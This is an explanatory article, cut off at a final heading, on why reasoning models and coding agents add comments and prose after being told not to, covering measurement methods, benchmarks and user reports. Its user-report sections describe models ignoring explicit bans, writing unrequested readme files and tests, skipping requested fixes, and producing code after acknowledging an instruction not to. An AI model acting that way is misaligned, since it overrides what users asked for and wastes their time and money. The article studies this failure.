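# Why reasoning models add code comments and prose they were told to leave out

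## What counts as adding comments or prose against instructions?

Language models often add comments to the code they write or surround it with greetings, explanations and summaries, and some do so even after the user has told them not to. The failure is minor, but it is hard to explain in reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before their final answer. They have ample room to consider a short instruction before writing any code.

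Two-Sum, a stock exercise from programming interviews, serves as an example. Given a list of numbers and a target, the program must return the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. Suppose the instruction is "output only code, no comments". A compliant answer in the language Python consists of the program and nothing else:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(nums):
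        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
        seen[n] = i
    return []
```

An answer with comments inside the code breaks the instruction:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    """Return the indices of two numbers that add up to target."""
    # Map each value to its index
    seen = {}
    # Loop over the list
    for i, n in enumerate(nums):
        # Check whether the complement is in the map
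        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
        seen[n] = i  # store the value
    # No pair found
    return []
```

So does an answer that leaves the code clean and puts explanation around it:

```text
Sure! Here is an efficient solution using a hash map:

def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(nums):
        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
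        seen[n] = i
    return []

This runs in linear time because it visits each number once.
```

A comment is text in a program that the computer does not execute. In Python, a `#` starts a comment that runs to the end of the line. A comment on its own line is a block comment, and one that follows code is an inline comment. A docstring is a triple-quoted description of a function, placed under the function's name, and it also counts as a comment here. Surrounding prose is any greeting, explanation or summary outside the code.

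The program is the same in all three answers, so testing whether it works doesn't distinguish them. Researchers usually score generated code by pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, as judged by tests. Comments don't affect that score, and neither does surrounding prose if it is removed before the code runs. Otherwise, a script that runs the whole answer as Python will stop with an error at "Sure!".

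### How a reasoning model produces code

A language model writes one token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one, at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software chooses one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the software chooses the most probable token, and at higher values it chooses less probable tokens more often.

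Unless a developer adds a filter, nothing in this loop checks the text against the instruction. The words "no comments" are tokens in the input, and they work only by making a `#` less probable where the model would otherwise have written one. If a `#` appears anyway, it stays, and the comment it opens becomes part of the text from which the model computes the code below it. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) study comments for this reason.

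The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, including a lot of commented code, and then adjust it towards outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. Part of this adjustment often uses scores from a reward model, which is trained on preferences to score outputs.

A reasoning model goes through the same loop but divides its output into two parts. It first writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that is often hidden from the user, in which it may try out approaches and check them. It then writes the final answer for the user, which here consists of the code and any text around it. A ban on comments applies only to the final answer, so a model can discuss Two-Sum in plain English for a thousand words in its chain of thought and still comply.

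The input consists of a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, normally from whoever built the application, and a user prompt, which holds the request. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the system prompt cast the model as an expert Python programmer, and the user prompt gave a problem and asked for code between delimiters. To forbid comments, they added a policy to the system prompt that included the sentence "Do not include inline comments, block comments, docstrings, or any explanatory text." An instruction that forbids something, as this one does, is called a negative constraint. For some problems, the user prompt also contained an answer template whose only line, `# YOUR CODE HERE`, was itself a comment.

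### Coding agents, harnesses and context files

Much programming with language models now happens through coding agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run commands through software tools, usually over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and a set of standing instructions. A project can add its own instructions in a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness passes to the model.

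A developer can therefore ban comments in the conversation or in a context file, and the harness may already include a rule about them. One developer, writing at Big Machine, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked him to confirm that he wanted comments because his request contradicted the instructions of the "coding harness". This is a single account, and the harness instructions in it favored fewer comments, but a model may have received instructions that the user has not seen.

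Context files also tend to grow. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) describes how people usually add a rule when a model makes a mistake, then keep the old rules when a new model arrives. A line about comments may end up among dozens of unrelated rules.

### Talkative defaults and violations

A model that adds comments when nobody has forbidden them is following a default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses a request for code to explain why defaults are needed. Without guidance on style, the model could reasonably return a detailed explanation or just runnable code. In the April 2025 version, users can override some defaults only explicitly, while hints in the context can also override others, which the document calls guidelines. (OpenAI has since revised the text, including on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release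 Notes* (2026).) An earlier draft by OpenAI (2024) planned a setting called "interactive" to control surrounding prose. The model would chat and ask questions when the setting was on, and avoid anything beyond the requested content when it was off.

Models differ widely in how much they comment by default. Pan and colleagues measured comment share, the fraction of tokens in the generated code that lie inside comments, for 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80% of the problems, comment share ranged from 0.1% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B to 71.4% for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both solved about 81%. These figures don't measure whether models follow instructions about comments, because the standard LiveCodeBench prompt contains none.

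A violation is output that contains something an explicit instruction in the model's input forbade. Each part of this definition excludes cases that users commonly report as disobedience.

A comment counts as added against instructions only if the instructions explicitly ruled it out. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *How to tell the model not write unnecessary comments*, a user asked Claude 4 Sonnet to animate a button and found the label above it changed to "drawButton (added Scale Animation)". The post mentions no rule against comments, so this is an annoying default and doesn't count. Any comment breaks a rule against all comments, but whether it breaks a rule against "redundant" or "unnecessary" ones may depend on who judges it. Pan and colleagues give some idea of the difficulty. One of them and a language model separately labelled the same 100 comment snippets by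 purpose. They agreed well on whether a snippet gave the reason for a design choice, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected from chance, 1 is perfect). On whether it described what a particular line or block does, kappa was only 0.02.

The instruction must also have reached the model. According to Anthropic's *Debug your configuration*, when Claude Code ignores an instruction, the usual cause is that the file did not load, loaded from an unexpected location, or lost out to another file. Anthropic gives no figures for "usual", but the ways to lose an instruction are concrete, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists several:

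- Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. A ban that stands only in AGENTS.md has no effect until a CLAUDE.md imports or links to that file.
- A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only when the agent reads a file there.
- The harness strips block-level HTML comments from the file before passing it on, so a ban written inside one never arrives.
- An instruction typed only into the conversation can vanish when the harness condenses a long session to free up space. The harness reloads the CLAUDE.md at the root of the project after such a step.

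The command `/context` lists the context files loaded at the start of a session, and a report of disobedience is much stronger if its writer has used it to check that the ban loaded. If the ban did load, Anthropic attributes the failure to vague instructions, contradictions between files, or a file so long that individual rules get less attention. Output that breaks a clear ban is still a violation, even if the length of the file may explain it.

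Finally, the output must contain something the instruction forbade. "Output only code" is ambiguous about fences, the lines of backticks that chat models commonly put above and below code. Fences are not code, but they are not really explanation either, and many user prompts ask for them, so they count as a violation only if the instruction names them.

### Kinds of unwanted text

Comments and prose of several kinds turn up in these complaints, and a model can avoid one kind while producing another. Applied to Two-Sum, they look like this:

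| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Restatement of the next line | `# Loop over the list` |
| Note about the edit just made | `# Now uses a dictionary instead of nested loops` |
| Reasoning written into the file | `# Store after the lookup, or a number could pair with itself` |
| Placeholder for omitted code | `# ... rest of the function unchanged` |
| Docstring | `"""Return the indices of two numbers..."""` |
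| Summary outside the code | "This runs in linear time because..." |

Few people defend comments that restate the code or describe an edit. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for adding comments to existing code, and even that prompt rules out both kinds. Its example of an overly literal comment is `i = 0 // set i to 0`. An edit note is written for the person who requested the change. It tells little to someone who opens the file later without seeing the earlier version, and version control, the software that stores a project's history, already records the change.

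Reasoning written into the file violates a "no comments" instruction even when it is useful. The example in the table explains why two lines are in a particular order, which a maintainer might want to know. It resembles what a model would write in its chain of thought, but that alone does not show that it came from there.

A placeholder does more damage than the other kinds because it replaces code. A user who pastes the answer over the old file loses the code that the placeholder replaced. One snippet in another Cursor thread, *Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments*, contains an edit note ("Add to protocol"), a placeholder ("... existing methods") and restatements within a few lines. The user's rules forbade only redundant comments, but the examples they gave included a placeholder much like the one in the snippet.

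### Comments that do a job

Some comments are instructions to other software. In Python, `# noqa` tells a linter, which checks code for likely errors and poor style, to skip a line. `# type: ignore` does the same for a type checker, which checks that values are of the expected kind. In JavaScript, `// eslint-disable-next-line` tells the linter ESLint to skip the next line. In Go, a line that begins `//go:build` determines whether the compiler includes the file. Deleting one of these comments can change the build or make a check fail that used to pass. Licence headers have a legal purpose. The MIT licence, for example, requires copies of the software to keep its copyright notice.

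"No comments" is therefore ambiguous in real projects, though not for Two-Sum. Most users who write it presumably mean explanatory comments and would want to keep a type-checker directive, but the words cover both. Python docstrings are a similar case. Python treats them as strings, stores them with the function and can display them as help text, so a programmer may sincerely believe that a docstring is not a comment. Pan and colleagues avoided the question by naming docstrings in their ban.

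Instructions against comments can also be unclear about existing ones. In their policy, Pan and colleagues ask for the final code "with all comments removed", which is harmless when the model writes a new program. But an agent editing an old file could take the same words to mean that it should delete every existing comment. The user in the Cursor thread foresaw this and added a rule against deleting comments. If the instruction is only "no comments", an agent that adds a new explanatory comment has violated it, but one that keeps old comments has not clearly done so.

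### What unwanted comments cost

The most direct cost is money. Pan and colleagues point out that providers bill comments as output tokens, and at a comment share of 71.4%, about five of every seven tokens in the code are comments. Comments also take time to read. The commented Two-Sum above has twelve lines where seven would do, and a reviewer has to read the extra five to find out that they add nothing.

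Comments also go out of date. If somebody later replaces the dictionary in Two-Sum with a different method but leaves the comment "Map each value to its index" in place, the file contains a false statement that no test will catch. DoltHub (2026), a database company, argues that a stale comment is worse than none and that comments hurt coding agents more than they help, though this is the opinion of experienced programmers and isn't backed by measurements. A user's perspective on the same problem appears in a reply in the thread about the animated button, which describes the agent finding an old comment long after the change and taking it as guidance.

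## How are these failures measured?

Two researchers can test the same model under the same ban on comments and report very different results if one counts the answers that broke the ban and the other counts how much comment text they contained. The first score is strict compliance, the share of outputs with no forbidden text. The second is mean comment share, which averages the comment share of the individual programs:

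```text
strict compliance  = outputs with no forbidden text / all outputs

mean comment share = (s1 + s2 + ... + sN) / N
                     where s = comment tokens in a program / all tokens in it
```

Suppose a model writes two sets of 100 programs under a ban on comments. In set A, 90 programs have no comments and the other 10 have a comment share of 60%. In set B, all 100 programs have a comment share of 6%. The mean comment share is 6% in both sets, but strict compliance is 90% in A and 0% in B. Someone who pays by the token would hardly notice the difference, but someone whose build rejects any file with a comment could work with A and not with B.

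The mean equals the share of programs that contain comments multiplied by the average comment share among those programs, which is 10% × 60% in A and 100% × 6% in B. A mean of 6% is therefore compatible with any strict compliance from 0% to almost 94%. Pan and colleagues report mean comment share, not strict compliance, for their ban on comments, so their average of 6.3% across 14 models could come from a few heavily commented programs or from a short comment in nearly every one.

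The average comment share also depends on whether each program or each token counts equally. If one program has 10 tokens, 5 of them in comments, and another has 990 tokens and no comments, the mean of their comment shares is 25%, but comments make up only 0.5% of all the tokens. Both figures are correct, so a report should specify which one it gives.

Both scores need a comparison run without the ban, because a model that rarely comments will appear to comply even if the instruction has no effect on it. Pan and colleagues ran each model on the same 1,055 problems with and without the policy, at temperature 0 and with one output per problem. Small samples also make the scores imprecise. If 90 of 100 outputs are clean, the 95% confidence interval for strict compliance runs from about 83% to 94%, so a gap of a few points between two models tested on 100 problems each could easily be due to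 chance.

### Finding the comments

A measuring script first has to separate the code from the rest of the answer. If the answer contains code fences, the code is the text between them, and any visible text outside them violates an instruction to "output only code". If there are no fences, the script can try to parse the whole answer as a program. If parsing fails, the answer may contain prose or may just be broken code, so someone has to read it or write another rule. An answer with two code blocks, such as a function and an example of its use, also needs a rule.

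Pan and colleagues count only the tokens in the code, not the surrounding explanation, although their ban covered "any explanatory text". A model that moved its explanation from the comments to a paragraph below the code would therefore get a lower comment share but still break the instruction.

The next job is to find the comments inside the code. Searching for `#` seems enough for Python, but it isn't:

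```python
wall = "#"
link = "https://example.com/#top"
total = 0  # running sum
```

The search flags all three lines, but only the last one has a comment. In the other two, the `#` is part of a string, which is text that the program uses as data. Programming puzzles often mark walls on a map with `#`, so a solution with no comments may still contain one. This false alarm barely changes the mean comment share, but it counts a compliant program as a violation, so detection errors distort strict compliance much more.

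A tokenizer for the programming language solves this. (It is a different tool from the tokenizer of a language model, which cuts text into tokens without regard to the grammar of Python.) It reads the program from the start, keeps track of where strings begin and end, and labels each piece as a name, a number, a string, a comment and so on. Python comes with one:

```python
import io, tokenize

def find_comments(source):
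    tokens = tokenize.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(source).readline)
    return [t.string for t in tokens if t.type == tokenize.COMMENT]
```

On the three lines above, this function returns only `# running sum`. Other languages need their own tokenizers. In shell scripts, `$#` is the number of arguments, and in JavaScript a `//` inside a string is often part of a web address. A tokenizer can also fail on a program that is cut off when the model reaches its output limit. The researcher must then either count the output as a failure or exclude it, and the choice can change the score.

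This function misses docstrings because Python's tokenizer labels them as strings. Finding them takes a parser, which works out the structure of the program. A string is a docstring if it is the first statement of a file, class or function. A triple-quoted string stored in a variable is data, so a script that counts every triple-quoted string as a comment overcounts. Some programmers also leave an unused string in the middle of a function as a block comment. Python does not treat it as a docstring, but a reader would call it a comment, so a strict check should count it.

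Comments that tools use, such as `# noqa` and `//go:build`, need to be on a list of exceptions. So does `#!/usr/bin/env python3` on the first line of a script, which Python ignores but the operating system uses to choose the program that runs the script. The cleanest solution is to report strict compliance both with and without the exceptions.

When a coding agent edits an existing file, the script must also compare the new version with the old one and count only the comments the agent added. Otherwise it would count earlier programmers' comments as the agent's.

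### When a model does the judging

A parser can check whether code obeys a ban on all comments, but it can't determine whether a comment is redundant, or whether a sentence below the code is an unnecessary summary or a warning the user asked for. Researchers often use a second language model, called the judge, to answer these questions. They give it the output and a list of labels with definitions, ask for an answer in a fixed format, and count the labels it assigns.

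The judge makes mistakes, so a person should label a sample of the same outputs independently. The simplest comparison is the percentage of cases in which the two agree, but this is misleading when one label is very common, because two careless judges who nearly always choose it will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
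```

Pan and colleagues' check of 100 snippets shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. The human found at least one comment describing what the code does in 85% of the snippets, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, found one in 88%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 76.6% of the snippets. They agreed on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or 0.36, which looks poor. They agreed on 87% when labelling whether a snippet gave a reason for a choice, but kappa was much higher because those labels were split much more evenly between yes and no.

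Kappa can understate agreement when one label is much more common than the other, so Pan and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common a label is. AC1 was 0.80 for the broad label, comments describing what the code does. But testing a ban on "redundant" comments requires the finer label, on which the human and the judge hardly agreed beyond chance. A total ban is therefore a better choice for researchers who can choose which ban to test, because it doesn't depend on that label.

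High agreement with a single human annotator also doesn't establish that a second person would have chosen the same labels.

### Benchmarks with checkable instructions

Most of the published evidence on instruction following comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Many of them are modeled on IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which uses only instructions that a short script can check. One prompt asks for an email of at least 500 words that includes the keywords "correlated" and "experiencing", and the script counts the words and looks for the keywords. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark for agents, reports that IFEval contains 541 prompts with an average of 1.5 such instructions each.

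IFEval has two main scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. If a model writes the required 600 words but omits the required keywords, it gets credit for the length at the instruction level and no credit at the prompt level. For a prompt whose only constraint is a ban on comments, both scores are the same as strict compliance.

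Zhou and colleagues also computed a "loose" version of each score. The script checks the answer again after removing its first or last line, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. This is sensible for checking whether an email has 500 words, but it hides unwanted prose around the answer, so the strict scores are the better measure of that failure. IFEval includes negative constraints, such as bans on commas or certain words, but none on code comments.

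Several groups have since applied the method to code. *CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds requirements to existing programming tasks and includes a test for each requirement. The requirements fall into nine types, distilled from comments that human reviewers made on real code. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains problems with constraints in eight programming languages, each written in English and Chinese versions by computer science graduates. Qi and colleagues paired the system prompts of 50 existing agents, including Cursor, with about 20 user requests each.

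| Benchmark | Size | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIF-Bench, by Wang and colleagues | 122 tasks, 879 added instructions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 58.7% on the plain tasks, 40.1% with one added instruction |
| IFEvalCode, by Yang and colleagues | 810 problems in two languages, 1,620 samples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in English: 38.5% correct, 22.6% followed the instructions |
| AGENTIF, by Qi and colleagues | 707 prompts, 8,415 constraints | Best on single constraints: o1-mini, 59.8%. Best on whole prompts: QwQ-32B, 27.2% |

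These percentages are not comparable with one another, and none estimates how often models fail to follow instructions in ordinary use. In CodeIF-Bench, an answer must pass the tests for both the original task and the added instruction, so a program that follows the instruction but contains a bug counts as a failure. IFEvalCode scores the two separately. On shell scripts, GPT-4.1 followed the instructions in 52% of cases and wrote correct code in 40%. IFEvalCode's annotators removed questions that half of a group of models could answer, so its low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen.

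The results table for IFEvalCode also probably contains a copying error. Qwen3-32B has the same 18 values with its reasoning mode on and off, and the rows for two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, match each other exactly. Comparisons based on these four rows are therefore unreliable.

In AGENTIF, a script checks some constraints and GPT-4o judges others. For a third group, GPT-4o extracts the relevant part of the answer and a script then checks it. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Qi and colleagues removed the chain of thought before scoring, which is the right choice for a ban that applies only to the final answer.

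On AGENTIF, o1-mini meets 59.8% of individual constraints and meets every constraint in 26.9% of prompts. An average prompt has 11.9 constraints, so if the model met each one independently with a probability of 59.8%, it would meet all of them only about 0.2% of the time. Some of the difference arises because the number of constraints varies from prompt to prompt and the scoring skips conditional constraints whose condition did not arise, but failures evidently also cluster in some prompts. An average over constraints therefore can't be used to predict how a model will treat one particular rule.

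The main weakness of all these benchmarks for this question is that their total scores show little about whether models obey bans on comments. The types of requirement that Wang and colleagues name include exception handling, input and output conditions, code standards and "annotation coverage", but none is a ban on comments. Yang and colleagues give code style, variable names, algorithms, running time and number of lines as examples of their constraints. Some of the agent prompts in AGENTIF may contain rules about comments, but Qi and colleagues report scores only for broad types such as formatting and tool use. Even if a benchmark contains a few bans on comments, a model could break them all with almost no effect on its total score.

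Two other benchmarks fit the same description. *CodeIF* (2025), which is separate from CodeIF-Bench, sorts its constraints on generated code into eight categories. *CIFE* (2025) has 1,000 Python tasks, uses a model as judge, and combines correctness and full adherence to the constraints into one score. This score helps rank models but makes it even harder to tell how well a model follows a single rule.

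The published scores are also old, because the models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025 and several generations have followed them. None of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested is a reasoning model.

Most of these tests consist of one request and one answer, so they miss the situation behind many complaints, in which a user states a rule early in a session and the agent breaks it an hour later. CodeIF-Bench partly covers this with a version that adds instructions over several rounds. On the simpler tasks, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 51.4% with one added instruction to 30.0% over several rounds. But an answer in a late round must also pass the tests for all the earlier instructions, so the drop reflects both forgetting and more chances to fail. Wang and colleagues ran the multi-round version only on tasks that don't depend on other code in a project, because models did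 so badly on tasks inside real projects.

### Instructions in real context files

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined what three agents, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, had done in public projects on GitHub. They collected 621 distinct versions of context files and matched them with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that the agents had made in 268 repositories while those versions were in force.

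Checking thousands of differently worded rules by hand would have taken far too long, so they automated the work in three stages.

1. **Extraction.** A language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, pulled 14,902 candidate instructions out of the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that the model classed as explicit, as describing something an agent can do, and as leaving a trace in the changed files. "Run the linter" fails on the last point because the files don't show whether anyone ran it.
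2. **Conversion into scripts.** For each instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. A script qualified if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60% of the pairs it got right. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions.
3. **Application.** Each script ran on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had at least one such commit, and these yielded 18,594 checks.

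The second stage is the weak point. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common fault was requiring an exact match to an example from the context file, such as a particular file name, which made compliance look worse than it was. But 62.3% of the accepted scripts also returned "compliant" when given a commit with nothing relevant in it. Voria and colleagues filtered out irrelevant commits by file type, but any that got through raised the score. They can't tell whether the scripts overstate or understate compliance overall.

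Each instruction's compliance rate is the share of relevant commits that followed it. The mean rate across all instructions was 59.8%, and the median was 100%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the other 8.3% some of the time. As with sets A and B, few individual cases were close to the mean. Part of the split is due to small samples, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and 26.3% had exactly one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% had a rate of 0% or 100%.

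Compliance by category looked like this:

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
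| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Management | 24 | 44.6% | 0% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Maintenance | 15 | 85.3% | 100% |

Another six categories had two to nine instructions each, too few to compare. When Voria and colleagues restricted the analysis to instructions with at least three or at least five relevant commits, the only difference in the table that remained statistically significant was the one between implementation details and testing. The low figure for development process, which covers matters such as commit message format, may be real, but it is based on few cases.

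Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot (1,137 instructions), 52.2% for Claude Code (799) and 51.2% for Codex (117). Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up in the stricter analyses, but its lead over Codex did not. These results don't show that Copilot is better at following instructions, because the three agents worked in different projects with different rules and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

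Voria and colleagues give no separate figure for code comments. A rule about comments could fall under documentation or implementation details, and both categories also cover many other things, so the 60.2% for documentation is not a compliance rate for "no comments". The scripts and compliance data are public, so it may be possible to pick out the rules about comments and score them separately.

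The scripts that check each commit receive the full text of every changed file before and after the commit, but no list of the lines that changed, and in practice they check the final version of the file. Under a rule like "do not add comments", an agent that edits one line of an old, heavily commented file could therefore fail without having written a comment.

Commits also lack some of the evidence needed to measure these failures. They don't include the conversation, so if a user asked for comments in the chat, obeying that request looks like a violation of the context file. They also don't show earlier edits, so if a developer deletes twenty unwanted comments before committing, the agent appears to have complied. There is no run without the context file for comparison, so some of the compliance may be what the agent would have done anyway. Surrounding prose hardly appears in commits because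 agents write their greetings and summaries in the chat, not in the project's files.

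## What do user reports and controlled tests show?

Many complaints about unwanted comments are about a model's default behavior. In *I do not want comment lines to be added when writing code*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had not yet told the model to leave out comments finds that they slow down the answers and asks how to avoid them. A reply suggests telling the model to "Strictly only return code without any additional comment lines". Other users do describe a model that broke an explicit ban, but few give enough detail to check the claim.

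### Reports of broken bans

One of the clearest reports comes from a user of Google AI Studio, a website where developers can try Google's Gemini models. In *Gemini as a Code Helper*, the user posts all seven lines of the system instructions, and three of them contain the words "NO COMMENTS IN MY CODE". Comments appeared "almost every time" anyway. The example is a line of PHP that adds an id column to a database table:

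```php
$table->id(); // Standard auto-incrementing primary key
```

No reasonable exception covers this comment. It isn't a directive to another tool, and a PHP programmer would learn nothing new from it. But the user doesn't give the version of Gemini. Someone from Google's side asked for the version and the full prompt, and the thread ends there. The post is undated, but it can't be older than February 2025, because the instructions mention version 12 of the Laravel framework, which came out that month. The user typically asked for a new file that followed the pattern of an existing one, so any comments in the existing file would have given the model something to copy.

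A developer writing as jkendall327 reports in an undated note that Claude 3.7 and "especially" Gemini 2.5 Pro add pointless comments however forcefully they are told not to. The note calls both models new, so it probably dates from 2025. It doesn't quote the instructions that failed. The models did follow a rule in a context file about how to label their comments, so at least some of the developer's instructions reached them.

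*Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments* reports the problem with Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The rules forbade only redundant comments, and they were in both the user settings and the project rules for Swift and Python files.

These reports are all incomplete, but they are good evidence that the failure happens, because the PHP example alone is hard to explain any other way.

### Unrequested files and prose

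Models can also put explanations in separate files. In *Gemini 2.5 doing way more than asked for, always* (2025), a Cursor user lists prohibitions they now include in every prompt, such as "Don't make a readme about the fix" and "Don't write tests I didn't ask for". According to the user, Gemini 2.5 ignored them and often skipped the requested fixes too. The software version in the post dates it to mid-June 2025. The user had been happy with a preview version of the model and was unsure whether to blame the model itself or changes to Cursor's integration.

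Another Cursor user makes a similar complaint in *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*. The .md files are documentation in Markdown, a simple text format, and they mostly repeat what the user already knows. The user thinks only Claude models do this, but the complaint about Gemini's readme files suggests otherwise. Scripts that look for comments in code or count the prose in a chat would miss these files.

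Some users report the opposite problem, where the model writes code they told it to leave out. *Critical Failure in Instruction Following & Negative Constraints Adherence (Gemini)* reports that Gemini acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT generate code yet" and then produced long blocks of code. If this account is accurate, a tendency to explain can't be the only cause of these failures, because here the forbidden text was the code itself. The post also claims that the model puts completing patterns ahead of the user's restrictions, and it quotes the model admitting to "laziness". Neither is evidence of the cause, because the claim is the user's guess and the model generates an apology the same way it generates code, by producing likely text.

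### Newer models and their developers' accounts

Many complaints about 2026 models concern their prose. On August 20, 2026, the newsletter The Daily Claude summarized several posts about wordy or unreadable output from Claude Opus. One user had tried output styles, project-specific system prompts and edits to CLAUDE.md, then paused some side projects to avoid reading the output. The summary doesn't quote those instructions, so it isn't clear whether the model broke a ban or only fell short of a request for better style.

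Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists response verbosity and "agentic narration", the commentary an agent writes about its own work, among the behaviors that most often need tuning in that model. According to the blogger desty's summary of a similar guide for Claude Fable 5, that model may also tidy the surrounding code and add comments that describe the next line when asked to fix one bug. Both guides describe default behavior, and neither reports that the models break explicit bans.

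The most informative account is Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published on July 24, 2026. Claude Code's system prompt used to include the instruction "default to writing no comments" and limit any comment to one short line. Anthropic says that without such a rule, older models' comments would have been wrong in many cases. The company has since removed more than 80% of the system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the new version includes an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

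The old rule may explain why Claude Code asked the developer at Big Machine to confirm that he wanted comments. It also makes older complaints harder to interpret, because the model had instructions to avoid comments even when the user had never mentioned them. In the newer version, the model is instructed to make new code look like existing code, which on a heavily commented project amounts to an instruction to add comments.

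### What the reports leave out

Forum posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because users who get clean code have no reason to post. The Google AI Studio user estimates that 30% of interactions are spent reminding the model about the requested format, but this is one person's impression and covers formatting in general.

Most reports also leave out the full input. A typical post contains a rule and a snippet of output, without the rest of the conversation, the files the model had read, or the harness's instructions. In a reply to *Auto mode doesn't pay attention to rules* on Cursor's forum, someone who handles such reports asks for the request ID, because they can't otherwise tell whether the ignored rule reached the model. They add that models usually follow negative rules less well than positive ones, but give no data.

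The harness can also change from one week to the next. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to reduce verbosity. The change affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. Someone who compared Opus 4.6's output on April 15 and April 18 could have seen a real difference and wrongly credited it to a new line in CLAUDE.md.

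According to Willison's (2026) summary of the company's account, this instruction was one of three faults in the harness, not the models, that led to two months of complaints about declining quality. Another fault came from a March 26 change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful, which to a user looks much like ignoring instructions.

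### How much models comment by default

The comment shares that Pan and colleagues measured without any ban help explain why so many complaints name the same few models. Their 88 models include several generations from the large developers:

| Model | Comment share by default |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 50.4% |
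| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.9% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.6% |

Gemini's code went from almost no comments with 1.5 Pro to mostly comments with the first 2.5 Pro in the table. Claude's comment share more than tripled between June 2024 and Claude Opus 4. Complaints could therefore have increased even if models had become no worse at obeying bans, because users had many more comments to forbid.

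But newer models don't always comment more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini writes almost no comments, while GPT-5.4-Nano, a later model from the same company, has a comment share of 39.4%. Of the 88 models, nine have a comment share below 2% and 40 have one above 20%.

The data give some support to users who call these comments pointless. Pan and colleagues sorted the comment lines from 13 of the models by purpose. The share that gave a reason for a choice ranged from 3.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 40.7% for GPT-5.4-Nano. Most of the other comment lines described what the code does.

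A rule against "inline comments", read literally, would miss nearly all of the comment text that the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Only 4.3% of its comment tokens were in inline comments, while 78.0% were in comments on their own lines and 17.7% were in docstrings.

These defaults can vary between runs of the same model. Pan and colleagues ran 14 of the models themselves and took the outputs of the other 74 from LiveCodeBench's public leaderboard, where other people had submitted them. Qwen3-235B-A22B was in both groups, and its comment share was 13.5% in the leaderboard submission and 37.7% in their own run. The submission also solved 80.4% of the problems, against 59.8% in their run, so the settings evidently differed, perhaps in whether the model reasoned first. The tasks were competition problems, which need short, self-contained programs that nobody will maintain, and a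 model may comment differently in a large project.

### Comments in real pull requests

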